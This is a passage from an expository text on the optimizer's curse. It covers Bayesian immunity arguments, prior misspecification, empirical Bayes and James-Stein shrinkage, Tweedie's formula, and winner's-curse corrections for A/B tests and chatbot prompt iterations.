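E[μ | V] = m + (V − m)(τ² + c)/(τ² + s² + 2c).

A higher estimate indicates a worse option only if c is below −τ². In that case, worse options get higher estimates on average.

### Searching with a cheap score

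Developers often alter a classifier's training images, for example by cropping or recolouring them, to help it classify new images. In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) compared ways of finding good alterations. Full training takes a lot of computation, so they first scored each candidate by training a classifier for one epoch, a single pass through the data. They then took up to ten of the best-scoring candidates from each search and trained a new classifier with each for 20 epochs.

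A brute-force search tried 6,000 combinations of standard operations. Two language models wrote their own programs for altering images, ten each. After further training on earlier candidates and their scores, the same models wrote 270 each. These are the results for one kind of classifier, a ResNet, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs:

| Search | Candidates | Best accuracy after one epoch | Best accuracy after 20 epochs |
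|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 6,000 | 61.2% | 81.2% |
| OlympicCoder | 10 | 47.1% | 87.3% |
| OlympicCoder with further training | 270 | 59.0% | 86.3% |
| Qwen | 10 | 51.4% | 81.4% |
| Qwen with further training | 270 | 59.7% | 88.8% |

Of the candidates trained for 20 epochs, those from brute force had the highest average score after one epoch but the lowest average accuracy after 20. Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to selecting from thousands of noisy scores, which favours the candidates with the most inflated scores. They argue that the language models avoided this problem because they proposed few candidates.

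The swapping argument makes noise alone an unlikely explanation. Across the 43 candidates retrained in this setting, the correlation between the one-epoch score and the final accuracy was −0.02. If the score were pure noise, picking the best of 6,000 would amount to picking at random from the brute-force pool, which would waste computation but wouldn't produce candidates worse on average than the pool. The correlation combines candidates from all the searches, so it doesn't measure how well the score ranks candidates within the brute-force pool. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the correlation was 0.76, and brute force ranked in the middle by both measures.

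Selection may still have done harm, because the one-epoch score has a systematic error. Strong random alterations slow early learning, even if they help later. Training on unaltered images gave 58.3% accuracy after one epoch, compared with 46.7% for TrivialAugment, a standard method that alters each image at random. After 20 epochs, the unaltered images gave 76.6% and TrivialAugment gave 80.4%. A search that uses the one-epoch score will tend to reject alterations that help only after longer training. Repeating the one-epoch runs would reduce the random noise but not this error.

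The other possible explanation is that the brute-force pool was worse from the start, because it contained only combinations of standard operations while the language models could write any program. Shrestha and colleagues describe a control that would separate the two explanations, but they did not run it. The control is to draw candidates at random from the brute-force pool, ignoring the one-epoch scores, and train with them for 20 epochs. Better results from the random candidates than from the top-scoring ones would mean that selection did harm, while equally bad results would mean that the pool was at fault. Every accuracy in the study comes from a single training run, so the control would need several runs per candidate to detect a small difference.

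## Whether a Bayesian agent escapes the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to calculate the posterior mean of every option's value and choose the option with the highest. A short proof shows that, under strong assumptions, an agent doing this correctly gets, on average, what it expects from the option it picks, even if earlier results determined which options it examined and when it stopped.

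### The argument

Let H be everything the agent has seen, meaning each computation it ran, in order, with its result. The argument has three premises:

- The agent's prior correctly describes how often different true values occur among the options it meets, and how likely each result of a computation is for given true values.
- The agent values each option i at its posterior mean given all of H, mᵢ = E[μᵢ | H].
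- The agent's choice depends only on H, apart from coin tosses or similar randomness that has nothing to do with the true values.

Let k be the option the agent picks. For any particular history H, the premises settle which option k is, so

E[μₖ | H] = mₖ.

Averaging both sides over all possible histories gives

E[μₖ] = E[mₖ],

and the expected disappointment is zero. This step uses the law of iterated expectations, by which the average of a conditional expectation is the ordinary expectation.

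This holds even if the agent does not pick the option with the highest posterior mean. If it picked the option with the lowest, it would get less, but still as much as it expected.

The rule that directed the computations makes no difference to the posterior either. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of the agent's decisions about what to compute and the probabilities of the results. The decisions depend on earlier results but not directly on the true values, so their probabilities are the same for every μ and cancel out in Bayes' rule. With a uniform prior, for example, an option that succeeds three times in a row has a posterior mean of 0.8, whether the agent had planned three trials or stopped there because it liked the results.

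### A worked example

In the earlier example with two options, the agent tries each once, and one of its policies is to retry option A only if both have failed. Suppose each option's success rate is independently 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. After one success, a rate of 0.75 is three times as likely as a rate of 0.25, so the posterior mean is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. The other posterior means are calculated the same way.

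| Results | Probability | Success rates of A and B | Posterior means of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.250 | 1 and 1 | 0.625 and 0.625 |
| Only A succeeds | 0.250 | 1 and 0 | 0.625 and 0.375 |
| Only B succeeds | 0.250 | 0 and 1 | 0.375 and 0.625 |
| Both fail, then A succeeds | 0.094 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.500 and 0.375 |
| Both fail, then A fails again | 0.156 | 0 and 0 | 0.300 and 0.375 |

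An agent that picks the option with the higher observed success rate, with ties going to A, expects 0.80 on average but gets 0.56. An agent that picks the option with the higher posterior mean expects 0.57 and gets 0.57. The two choose differently only in the last row, where A has failed twice and B only once, so the Bayesian agent gains little from better choices and benefits mainly from more accurate expectations.

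The Bayesian agent's expectation is right on average over the prior, but not for each pair of true success rates:

| True rate of A | True rate of B | What the agent expects | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Average | | 0.57 | 0.57 |

When both options are poor, the agent is badly disappointed, and pleasant surprises in the other three cases make up for it.

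### No expected drift

The law of iterated expectations also applies to a single step of deliberation. If mₜ is an option's posterior mean after t computations and Hₜ is the history up to then, then

E[mₜ₊₁ | Hₜ] = mₜ.

The next result may raise or lower the posterior mean, but the agent's expected change is zero. If the agent expected a computation to raise its estimate, it would have reason to raise the estimate now. In the example, A's posterior mean after one failure is 0.375. The retry succeeds with probability 0.375, which raises the posterior mean to 0.5, and otherwise lowers it to 0.3. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is again 0.375.

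The highest posterior mean, however, can rise in expectation. Before the retry, both options have a mean of 0.375. Afterwards, the agent picks A, with a mean of 0.5, if A succeeded, and B, with a mean of 0.375, if it did not. The chosen option's mean is therefore 0.42 on average. The agent will actually get 0.42 on average, because it can use the result of the retry to decide when to prefer A, so the increase is not a bias.

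### When the prior is wrong

If every option the agent met had a success rate of 0.25, it would keep expecting 0.50 and getting 0.25, even though it applied Bayes' rule correctly. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post, explains that the agent's estimates average over its prior, while its later disappointments average over the true values that occur, so the guarantee holds only if the two distributions match.

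In the normal model, suppose true values have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the estimates have independent errors, also with a standard deviation of 10. The agent knows everything about the model except the standard deviation of the true values. The table gives the average amount by which its posterior mean is too high.

| Standard deviation the agent assumes | One option picked at random | Best of two | Best of ten |
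|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −2.4 | −6.5 |
| 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited (no shrinkage) | 0 | 4.0 | 10.9 |

The same mistake in the prior does no harm on average when estimating the value of an option picked at random, but it causes a large error when estimating the value of the best of ten. The statistician Philip Dawid, who wrote about this problem in 1994, made this point in a remark printed under Senn (2013), *Dawid's Selection Paradox*. He said that when someone selects what to estimate after seeing the data, the result's sensitivity to the prior can be "enormously inflated".

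A very wide prior is therefore not neutral under selection. According to García Rasines's lecture notes, *Selective Inference*, such a prior has minimal influence when there is no selection, but under selection it implies that the true value is probably in a region where selection hardly matters. The 2019 blog post suggests that people usually assume too wide a prior because they want to express their ignorance, so the Bayesian correction removes only part of the overestimate.

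### An observer with a different prior

An agent and an observer can each reason correctly from different priors and disagree about whether the agent will be disappointed. Suppose the observer thinks that each of the agent's two possible actions has a 50% chance of success. The agent rates each action at 40% or 60%, independently and with equal probability, and picks the one it rates higher. It rates the chosen action at 60% in three cases out of four, so the chance of success it expects averages 55%. The observer expects the agent to succeed only 50% of the time, and therefore to be disappointed on average.

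Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that this happens generally when rational agents have differing priors. An agent trying to choose the action most likely to succeed is more likely to choose one whose chances it overestimates than one whose chances it underestimates. The same mechanism leads agents to credit successes to their own choices, blame failures on outside factors, and believe too often that they will outperform others.

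The roles can also be reversed. If the observer instead rated each action at 40% or 60%, independently of the agent's ratings, and picked the one it rated higher, it would expect to succeed 55% of the time on average, while the agent would expect the observer to succeed 50% of the time. The immunity argument does not settle who is right, because each side averages over its own prior. A record of how often such actions succeed could settle it.

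### Dawid's selection paradox

Classical statisticians correct an estimate if they used the data to choose what to estimate. Dawid pointed out in 1994 that Bayesians need no such correction, because their posterior already takes account of all the data, including the data used to make the selection. He saw nothing illogical in this, but thought many people would find it hard to accept. With a vague prior, the Bayesian estimate is nearly the same as the uncorrected classical one, which statisticians agree is wrong after selection. Dawid attributed the problem to the standard priors, which he said usually have "an unreasonable determinism property".

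Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid's*, illustrated this with an example from drug screening. A laboratory tests ten compounds and picks the one that looks most active. True activities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement errors have variance 4, so the posterior mean is one fifth of the measured activity. Senn simulated 500 compounds picked at random and 500 that were each the best of ten, then fitted a line to each group to predict true activity from measured activity. The slopes were 0.19 and 0.20, a difference due to chance. The best-of-ten compounds had higher measurements, but compounds with the same measurement were equally active on average in both groups.

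Senn explains that noisy measurements of the other nine compounds make no difference because someone who states this prior claims to know the exact distribution of true activities already, as if they had measured an unlimited number of compounds perfectly. A prior can be vague about one compound and still be "infinitely informative" about itself, as Senn put it in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (2012). In his 2013 post, he drew samples of different sizes from a normal prior and found that even 1,000 true values reproduced its shape only fairly well.

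Senn's alternative is a hierarchical prior, whose parameters are themselves uncertain. The ten compounds might belong to one chemical class with an unknown average activity, so that each measurement is also evidence about the class. In one of his examples, the error variance is 0.5, one compound measures 3 and the others average 1. If the compounds are independent, the posterior mean for the first one is 2, however many others there are. The table, calculated from Senn's formula, shows what happens with five compounds if part of the prior variance comes from differences between classes.

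| Share of the prior variance that lies between classes | Posterior mean of the compound measured at 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00 |
| A quarter | 2.08 |
| Half | 2.00 |
| Three quarters | 1.78 |
| All | 1.27 |

If the compounds in a class hardly differ, the other four measurements pull the estimate strongly toward their average. If the compounds differ a lot, those measurements can even raise the estimate slightly, because an average of 1 suggests that the class is better than the prior mean of 0.

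The hierarchical prior brings the Bayesian answer closer to the classical intuition without contradicting the immunity argument. Senn notes that once all the measurements are known, it doesn't matter whether the compound measured at 3 is the highest. The other measurements matter because they are evidence about the class. He was troubled that a single class provides little information about how much classes differ. The agent has to rely on its prior for an estimate of that variation, and the estimate can change the answer considerably.

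### Shared errors and forgotten scores

An agent that adjusts each option's estimate using only that option's score can lose its immunity to the curse, even if it has the right prior for each option on its own. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, examined this in Senn's model by comparing the winner's posterior mean given only its own score with its posterior mean given that score and the fact that it was the highest.

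Suppose there are ten compounds, the error variance is 4 and half the prior variance lies between classes. If the winner measures 3.25, its posterior mean given that score alone is 0.65. Given also that the score was the highest of ten, the posterior mean is 0.40. It is lower because the other nine scores, all below 3.25, are evidence that the class is worse than the winner's score alone would indicate. If the agent uses all ten scores, it needs no further adjustment for having picked the highest.

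The error can also go the other way. Lu and Deng let the measurement errors share a component, as they would if one badly calibrated instrument measured every compound. Adjusting each estimate separately then leaves the winner's estimate too high if the true values have more in common than the errors do, and too low if they have less in common. The estimate is right if the shared proportion is the same in both.

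Suppose an agent estimates the values of ten options. The true values are independent with a standard deviation of 10, and the errors in the estimates also have a standard deviation of 10, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two. If the agent shrinks each estimate separately, halving its distance from the prior mean, it will undervalue the option it chooses by about 3.1 on average. It would do better to compare each estimate with the average of the others, because a shared error shifts all of them together.

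Simulations of the same option can also share an error. Suppose options have a mean value of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and a program estimates one at 70 after a hundred simulations. If the program treats the simulations as independent, it may calculate that the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 5 and expect a true value of 66. If every simulation also relied on an evaluation function whose error for that option has a standard deviation of 10, the correct expectation is 58.9. More simulations would make the program more confident but would not reduce the shared error.

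### Results that the agent does not keep

A Bayesian must also calculate the posterior mean from every result, including disappointing ones. Senn's 2013 post gives a case in which a Bayesian must correct for selection. An experimenter takes 200 measurements of one treatment, divides them at random into ten groups of 20 and reports only the group with the highest average. If the errors are normal, that average is too high by 1.54 standard errors, and no prior over treatments makes it safe to treat the Figure as an ordinary average of 20 measurements. A reader who knows what the experimenter did can still get the right answer from Bayes' rule, but must use the probability that the highest of ten averages would have the reported value.

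García Rasines presents Daniel Yekutieli's distinction between two estimation problems. A university admits only students whose exam grade exceeds a threshold, and someone there sees only the admitted students' grades. They can use the ordinary posterior to estimate one admitted student's ability, provided that the prior describes all the students who took the exam. But they must correct for the missing grades when estimating the average ability of all the students at the school, because they are estimating one fixed quantity from selected grades.

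To correct for the filter, the agent divides the ordinary posterior by the probability that a result passes the filter, given the unknown quantity, and rescales. In one of García Rasines's examples, the prior and the error are both normal with variance 1, only positive results survive, and the observed result is 0.1. The correction lowers the posterior mean from 0.05 to about −0.58, because a result so close to the threshold suggests that many others fell below it.

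An agent that compares different options is like someone assessing individual students, since each option has its own true value. But if it reruns a noisy search on one option until the result looks good, and stores only the last run, it has to correct for that selection, as one would for the school. The simplest protection is to keep all the runs.

The record also has to include whatever guided the search. Suppose a colleague knows more than the agent and recommends further study only for options the colleague considers overrated. The recommendation is evidence about the true value, so the probabilities of the agent's decisions no longer cancel in Bayes' rule. If the agent ignores the reason for the recommendation, it will overvalue those options.

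### Agents that have not finished calculating

The argument assumes that the agent can calculate its posterior means exactly. A logically omniscient agent, one that knows everything that follows from what it knows, would know the value of every chess move from the rules and the position, so it would need no prior over those values. A program with limited time would need a prior over the results of its own calculations, and the meaning of such a prior is less clear.

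One workable answer is to treat the prior as a frequency. The program has already computed some features of the position, such as which pieces each side has left, and its prior is the distribution of true values among positions with those features. Searching further is then like learning an ordinary fact about the position. If the frequencies are right and the program uses them correctly, the immunity argument applies.

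But the program's probabilities also have to be consistent with one another, and it cannot fully check that they are. It might put its chance of winning at 60% after one move and 70% after another, without noticing that both lead to the same position. If it picks the second move because of the higher figure, it may be choosing the move with the larger error in its estimate. Dorst's rational agent also falls outside the argument because it cannot always tell what its evidence supports, which is why it can expect its confidence to rise.

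Approximating the posterior means also brings the curse back. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that adjusting the estimates only produces "a new batch" of estimates, so the agent may face the same problem again. The objection is correct only when the posterior means are approximate. Suppose ten options have the same exact posterior mean, and the agent's approximations have independent, mean-zero normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest approximation will be too high by about 3.1 on average.

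The agent could treat its approximations as evidence and adjust them too. But this requires another prior, over its approximation errors, and another calculation that may contain errors, so the agent has to stop adjusting at some point. It can benefit from the adjustment without fully modeling itself, which another commenter doubted even a superintelligent mind could do. If the errors left after adjusting are much smaller than the original ones, the remaining overestimate will usually be much smaller too.

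### The dispute over priors

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote that essay, called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward", but some of his readers were less satisfied. One said that they either had no prior or would have to produce one the same way they produced the estimates it was supposed to correct.

Christian Smith, a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell (and not the Smith of Smith and Winkler), developed this complaint in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). A wrong-way reduction, a term he takes from David Chapman, replaces a hard problem with a seemingly simple solution that turns out to be more problematic. He accepts that the Bayesian correction may work very well for an organization with many past estimates and precise measurements of the actual outcomes. Charities rarely have such data. For example, GiveWell's case for treating children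 for parasitic worms relied on follow-ups to a single study in a place where infections were much heavier than they usually are today.

In his view, inventing a prior does not fill this gap, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution." He expects that if someone asked several atheists how likely it is that an all-powerful god exists, some would say 10%, others 1% and others 0.001%. These answers are all low, but they could lead to very different decisions. He recommends looking for options that do well under several models, testing models where feedback is quick, and learning more about the subject.

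In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the post, one commenter replied that all this is good advice for any estimate, and asked what advice applies to someone who picks the best-looking charity but not to someone who picks one at random. Christian Smith answered that comparing several models is worth more effort where the curse is likely to be severe. The normal example supports him. An agent that misjudges how widely true values vary makes no error on average about a random option but a large one about the best of ten, so testing other plausible priors matters more after selection. His critics were also right that avoiding explicit priors does not avoid the curse. Another commenter pointed out that if people choose the option that looks good under the most models, they will tend to overestimate how many models favor it.

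Another commenter objected that Smith and Winkler's theorem about posterior means holds for any prior, and so implies nothing about the real world. In a version of the commenter's example with numbers added, an agent has nine coins and wants the one most likely to land heads. It knows that one coin lands heads 60% of the time. The other eight are fair, but the agent doesn't know this and gives each one's heads rate a uniform prior. It flips each coin twice. A coin with an unknown rate that lands heads twice has a posterior mean of 0.75, so the agent prefers it to the 60% coin. At least one fair coin does this 90% of the time, so the agent picks the best coin only 10% of the time, less often than if it had chosen at random. On average, it expects its chosen coin to land heads 73.5% of the time, but the actual rate is 51%.

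The reply was that the example relies on information the agent lacks, and that anyone who expected fair coins would not have used a uniform prior. On this reply, the agent reasoned well, but the guarantee still holds only for agents whose priors fit the options they face.

A rough prior can still be better than none. In the normal model, if the agent knows the correct mean and at least half the variance of its estimates comes from error, any partial shrinkage toward that mean leaves a smaller average error in the winner's estimate than taking the estimate at face value. Christian Smith's objection is strongest where the agent doesn't know even roughly what a typical option is worth.

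## Shrinking estimates toward a prior

An agent that has estimated many similar options can often use those estimates to learn what a typical option is worth. In the normal model, it needs the mean m and standard deviation τ of the true values. These and the error standard deviation s determine the posterior mean, m + b(V − m).

A wrong τ can undo most of the correction. Suppose ten options have true values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages about 2.18. The correct b is 0.5, so the option with that estimate is worth about 1.09 on average. An agent that assumes τ = 3 sets b at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 and reports an average of 1.96. Its average disappointment is 0.87, four fifths of what it would have been with no shrinkage.

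A wrong mean has a different effect. If the agent has the right τ but assumes a mean of 1 instead of 0, it overvalues every option, including the winner, by 0.5.

The ten estimates are evidence against the assumption that τ = 3. If τ were 3, their variance would be about 10, but it is about 2. A sample variance of 2 or less would then occur in fewer than one in a hundred sets of ten estimates.

### Learning the prior from many options

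Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the estimates being compared. In the simplest version, the agent uses the average of its estimates as the prior mean, m. The variance of the estimates is, on average, the prior variance τ² plus the error variance s², so the agent subtracts s² from the observed variance to estimate τ². It then uses these values to shrink each estimate toward m.

For example, a firm values eight projects at 30, 38, 44, 48, 52, 56, 62 and 70 million dollars, and its errors have a standard deviation of 10. The average is 50 and the sample variance is 167. Subtracting the error variance of 100 leaves 67 for τ². This makes b 0.40, so the firm should expect the best-looking project to be worth 58 million, not 70. The method depends on knowing s. A firm that underestimates its errors will mistake noise for real differences between projects and shrink too little.

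Even if the true variance of the estimates is 167, a new set of only eight projects would have a sample variance below 100 about a quarter of the time. The firm would then get a negative estimate of τ², replace it with zero and value all eight projects equally.

A full hierarchical model avoids this collapse by treating m and τ as unknown and giving them priors. The agent calculates how plausible each pair of values is given all the estimates, then averages the posterior means over the pairs, weighted by plausibility. This also widens the agent's uncertainty about each option, because it no longer treats b as known. The agent still has to choose priors for m and τ, but with hundreds of options the estimates usually outweigh that choice. With a single small group, like Senn's class of compounds, the choice can matter a lot.

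In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (July 2026), Andrew Gelman recalls that his 2007 paper on decision trees with Rogard and Lu, like Smith and Winkler's paper, proposed hierarchical Bayesian models as a remedy for the curse. It also proposed the parametric bootstrap, which uses a fitted model to simulate the whole process of estimating and choosing, then measures the resulting overestimate. Gelman thinks Smith and Winkler's paper is better and made a stronger case for the problem's importance.

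All these methods require the agent to decide which options belong together. If a firm pools software projects with oil wells, it may shrink its estimate for a good well toward the average for software projects. If it makes its groups very small, it can't estimate their means and spreads. The estimates can help the agent choose the groups, but they aren't enough when a project has few similar projects to compare it with.

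### The James–Stein estimator

Shrinkage can also be justified without a prior. Take k options with fixed true values and multiply every estimate by the same factor c. If the errors are independent, the expected total squared error is

c²ks² + (1 − c)²Σμᵢ².

The first term comes from noise and the second from shrinking the true values along with the noise. The total is smallest at

c = Σμᵢ²/(Σμᵢ² + ks²),

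which is below 1 for any true values. The economist Eric Rasmusen calls the version for one option the "oracle estimator". An agent can't use it directly, because it contains the unknown true value. With several options, however, the agent can estimate the denominator, since the squared estimates add up to Σμᵢ² + ks² on average.

In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published a formula of this kind for normal errors:

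c = 1 − (k − 2)s²/ΣVᵢ².

With three or more options, the James-Stein estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the unadjusted estimates, whatever the true values are. Efron and Morris reviewed it as an empirical Bayes method and applied it and its generalizations to problems that included predicting baseball averages and estimating disease rates. In each example, the mean squared error was less than half that of the unadjusted estimates.

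The guarantee covers only the total error. If one option is far better than the rest, the formula pulls its estimate down with the others, which may make that estimate less accurate.

The formula was not designed to correct for selection, but in the normal model with m = 0 it removes most of the optimizer's curse. One can show that it eliminates a proportion (k − 2)/(k − 1) of the winner's average overestimate. For the ten options above, that is eight ninths. The agent reports 1.21 for a winner worth 1.09, without having assumed any value for τ. (In about 5% of cases c comes out negative, and statisticians usually replace it with zero.)

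This formula barely shrinks the estimates when the options' values all lie far from zero. The agent can instead shrink them toward their average, using k − 3 in place of k − 2. For the firm's eight projects, c is then 0.57 and the estimate for the best-looking project is 61.4 million, compared with 58 million by the simpler method. The two figures differ by 3.4 million because eight estimates give little information about τ.

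### Tweedie's formula

The methods so far assume a normal prior or a single shrinkage factor. Tweedie's formula works for a prior of any shape, provided that the errors are normal with a known standard deviation s:

E[μ | V] = V + s² · d/dV log f(V).

Here f is the density of the estimates, which shows how common each value of V is across all the options. The agent can estimate f without first working out the prior.

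The proof takes two steps. Let g be the prior density of the true values. The density f(V) is the average, over g, of the normal density of V around μ. Differentiating that normal density with respect to V multiplies it by (μ − V)/s², so

f′(V)/f(V) = (E[μ | V] − V)/s².

Rearranging gives the formula, because f′/f is the derivative of log f. If the prior is normal, log f is a parabola with slope −(V − m)/(τ² + s²), and the formula reduces to m + b(V − m).

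Where f is falling, slightly lower estimates are more common than slightly higher ones, and the formula moves V down. The highest estimates usually lie in such a region, so Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) proposes the formula as a simple correction for the largest of many estimates. Efron traced its first publication to Herbert Robbins in 1956. He also discussed its limits, including the question of which other cases are relevant to the one being estimated.

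With 10,000 options like the ten above, about 69 estimates would fall between 2.8 and 3.0 and about 51 between 3.0 and 3.2. The logarithm of the count drops by 0.30 over a distance of 0.2, a slope of −1.5. An estimate of 3 therefore corresponds to an expected value of 1.5, which agrees with b = 0.5. But chance variation in the two counts gives the slope a standard error of about 0.9, so the agent can't estimate it reliably from two neighbouring counts.

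Geneticists face this problem when they select the DNA variants with the largest apparent effects. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a method that divides the range of the standardized estimates into intervals of equal width and estimates log f from how the estimates are distributed across them. Fitting a smooth curve reduces the noise, but the curve is least certain at the far end, where the winners are. With only ten options, the agent has to assume a shape for f, which means assuming something about the prior.

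### Extreme estimates and fat tails

Tweedie's formula shows that the correction to an extreme estimate depends strongly on the shape of the prior. With a normal prior, the agent subtracts (1 − b)(V − m), which grows with V. If the probability of high true values falls exponentially, the amount subtracted levels off at a constant. With a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped distribution with very fat tails, the amount is about 2s²/V for large V, which shrinks toward zero as V grows.

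An extreme estimate should shrink very little if a few options really are exceptional. Suppose 99% of true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the remaining 1% come from one with standard deviation 10, and all errors have a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 8 then almost certainly comes from an exceptional option, because an ordinary one would need a very unlikely combination of true value and error to produce it.

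The conclusion reverses if the errors have the fat tail. Suppose all true values have a standard deviation of 1, while 99% of the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1% have a standard deviation of 10. An estimate of 8 then almost certainly contains a large error.

| Estimate | Expected value if a few options are exceptional | Expected value if a few errors are exceptional |
|---|---|---|
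| 3 | 1.52 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 3.47 | 1.53 |
| 8 | 7.92 | 0.08 |

The distribution of the estimates is exactly the same in both cases, since each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error. An agent with one estimate per option therefore can't tell the cases apart, however many options it has. Tweedie's formula with s = 1 would give the middle column in both. To know whether to trust an estimate of 8, the agent needs separate evidence about its errors, which it could get by evaluating some options twice.

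### Local shrinkage at Meta

Companies test changes to their websites with A/B tests, which show the new version to randomly chosen users and the current version to others. They launch the changes that do well, so the measured gains of launched changes tend to be too high. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, propose a correction for such tests at Meta that is meant to avoid shrinking very good results too much when the normal prior is wrong.

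Their model gives each experiment a prior with mean 0 and variance λτ². The common variance τ² comes from past experiments, and λ is a "local shrinkage factor" that differs between experiments. If every λ is 1, the model is the ordinary normal one, which they call global shrinkage. Their hybrid method instead sets λ from the experiment's own estimate:

λ = (V² + τ²)/(4τ²).

The posterior mean is then V multiplied by

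(V² + τ²)/(V² + τ² + 4s²).

If τ and s are both 1, this weight is 0.20 for an estimate near 0, 0.50 for an estimate of 1.7, and 0.96 for an estimate of 10. Small estimates shrink more than they would under global shrinkage, and large estimates shrink less. Mudd and colleagues prove that the amount subtracted approaches zero as the estimate grows, and present this as a way to preserve the strongest signals.

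The method uses V twice, so an upward error in V raises the estimate and also weakens the shrinkage. For the ten options above, with the correct τ, it would estimate about 1.35 for a winner worth 1.09. Roughly a quarter of the original overestimate would remain, whereas the correct normal prior removes all of it.

Mudd and colleagues used simulations to compare the hybrid method with global shrinkage and with unadjusted estimates. They drew a true effect for each experiment, added normal noise, and kept the experiments whose estimates were significant at the 5% level. They then measured the average error, the mean squared error and how often 90% intervals contained the true effect.

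With the correct prior, global shrinkage had no average error among 10,000 simulated experiments, whatever the selection threshold. The hybrid method did worse as the noise increased, though it deteriorated much more slowly than the unadjusted estimates. They also tried three ways of getting the model wrong:

- The true effects had a higher mean than the assumed 0. Global shrinkage was best when the difference was small, but it got worse as the difference grew, and the hybrid method then did better.
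- The true effects had fatter tails than a normal distribution. With the fattest tails, global shrinkage was worse even than no adjustment, while the hybrid method beat the unadjusted estimates throughout.
- An experiment had to pass on two correlated measures, but the analysis used only one. As the correlation rose, global shrinkage pulled the estimates too far down. The hybrid method had less average error, but its mean squared error was higher and its intervals were wider than necessary.

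All these simulations used normally distributed errors, so none tested the case in which an extreme estimate comes from an extreme error. The hybrid method would leave such an estimate nearly unchanged.

The researchers also used 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. The average absolute difference from the repeat result, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for unadjusted estimates, 1.121 for global shrinkage (12% lower) and 1.012 for the hybrid method (21% lower). The repeat results contain noise that no method could have predicted, and Mudd and colleagues give no margin of error for the comparison.

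An earlier version of the paper, by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), also reports that coverage of the 90% intervals in these experiments was 92% without adjustment and 91% with either kind of shrinkage. Selection had therefore done little visible damage to the unadjusted intervals, so the experiments are a weak test of a method meant to repair them.

### Recomputing a chain of gains

Small overestimates can build up when an agent makes a series of selections. *SAGE* reports using its method to improve the instructions of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, over eight cycles. In each cycle, the developers tested up to three new versions against the current one for about 48 hours and excluded any that did worse on safety or flattery. They then adopted the version with the largest measured gain in next-day retention, the share of users who return the next day, or kept the current version if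 none beat it. Multiplying the measured gains gave a total improvement of 29.4%.

To correct this figure, the developers fitted a normal prior to all 19 candidates, including the losing ones. They then shrank the gain of each adopted version separately:

| Cycle | Standard error | b | Measured gain | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 0.12 | 5.91% | 1.63% |
| 2 | 2.74% | 0.32 | 2.45% | 1.48% |
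| 3 | – | – | None adopted | 0.00% |
| 4 | 4.46% | 0.15 | 1.52% | 1.10% |
| 5 | 2.43% | 0.37 | 5.12% | 2.56% |
| 6 | 2.42% | 0.38 | 1.77% | 1.30% |
| 7 | 2.16% | 0.43 | 3.09% | 1.91% |
| 8 | 3.07% | 0.27 | 6.53% | 2.53% |

The adjusted gains compound to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. The adjustment removes more than half of the original gain. The first cycle's estimate shrinks the most because its test was the noisiest, and it ends up below the fifth cycle's estimate even though the first cycle had the larger measured gain.

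The 13.2% depends heavily on the prior mean, the average gain of a candidate, which was fitted at 1.02%. If the prior had the same spread but a mean of zero, which Mudd and colleagues use for Meta's experiments, the adjusted gains would multiply to only 7.7%. The fitted mean comes from nineteen noisy results and has a standard error of roughly 0.8 percentage points. The developers acknowledge that the interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats the prior as known. The model also treats the candidates' errors as independent, although all the candidates in a cycle are compared with the same control group and so share its error.

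As a check, the developers ran a parametric bootstrap of the selection in each cycle. Subtracting the simulated overestimates gave a total gain of 11.1%. This result supports the size of the correction if the prior is right, but the check could not reveal a mistake in the prior, because the simulation drew its true effects from that same fitted prior. Retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period. The developers don't count this as confirmation, because the app was changing in other ways and there was no control group.

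Including the losing candidates was essential. If an agent repeatedly chose among ten options like those at the start of this section but stored only the winning estimates, those estimates would have a mean of 2.18 and a variance of 0.69. Because this variance is below the error variance of 1, the simple empirical Bayes method would set τ to zero and value every winner at 2.18, twice the winners' average true value.

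Published research is a filtered record of this kind, because striking results are more likely to be published. In *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) try to learn a prior from such a record. They use 326,060 z-scores (estimates divided by their standard errors) from the abstracts of medical papers published between 2000 and 2018. Their method, "selective tilting", accounts for selective reporting when it learns the distribution of true effects, but it has to make assumptions about how results came to be reported. An agent can avoid these assumptions by storing the estimates of the options it rejects.

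## Judging the chosen option on fresh evidence

To shrink an estimate, an agent needs some idea of what a typical option is worth. If it has no such idea, it can re-evaluate its chosen option using evidence it didn't use to choose. One way to do this is sample splitting, in which the agent divides its evidence into two parts, chooses an option using one part and evaluates that option using the other.

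### Why the fresh estimate is unbiased

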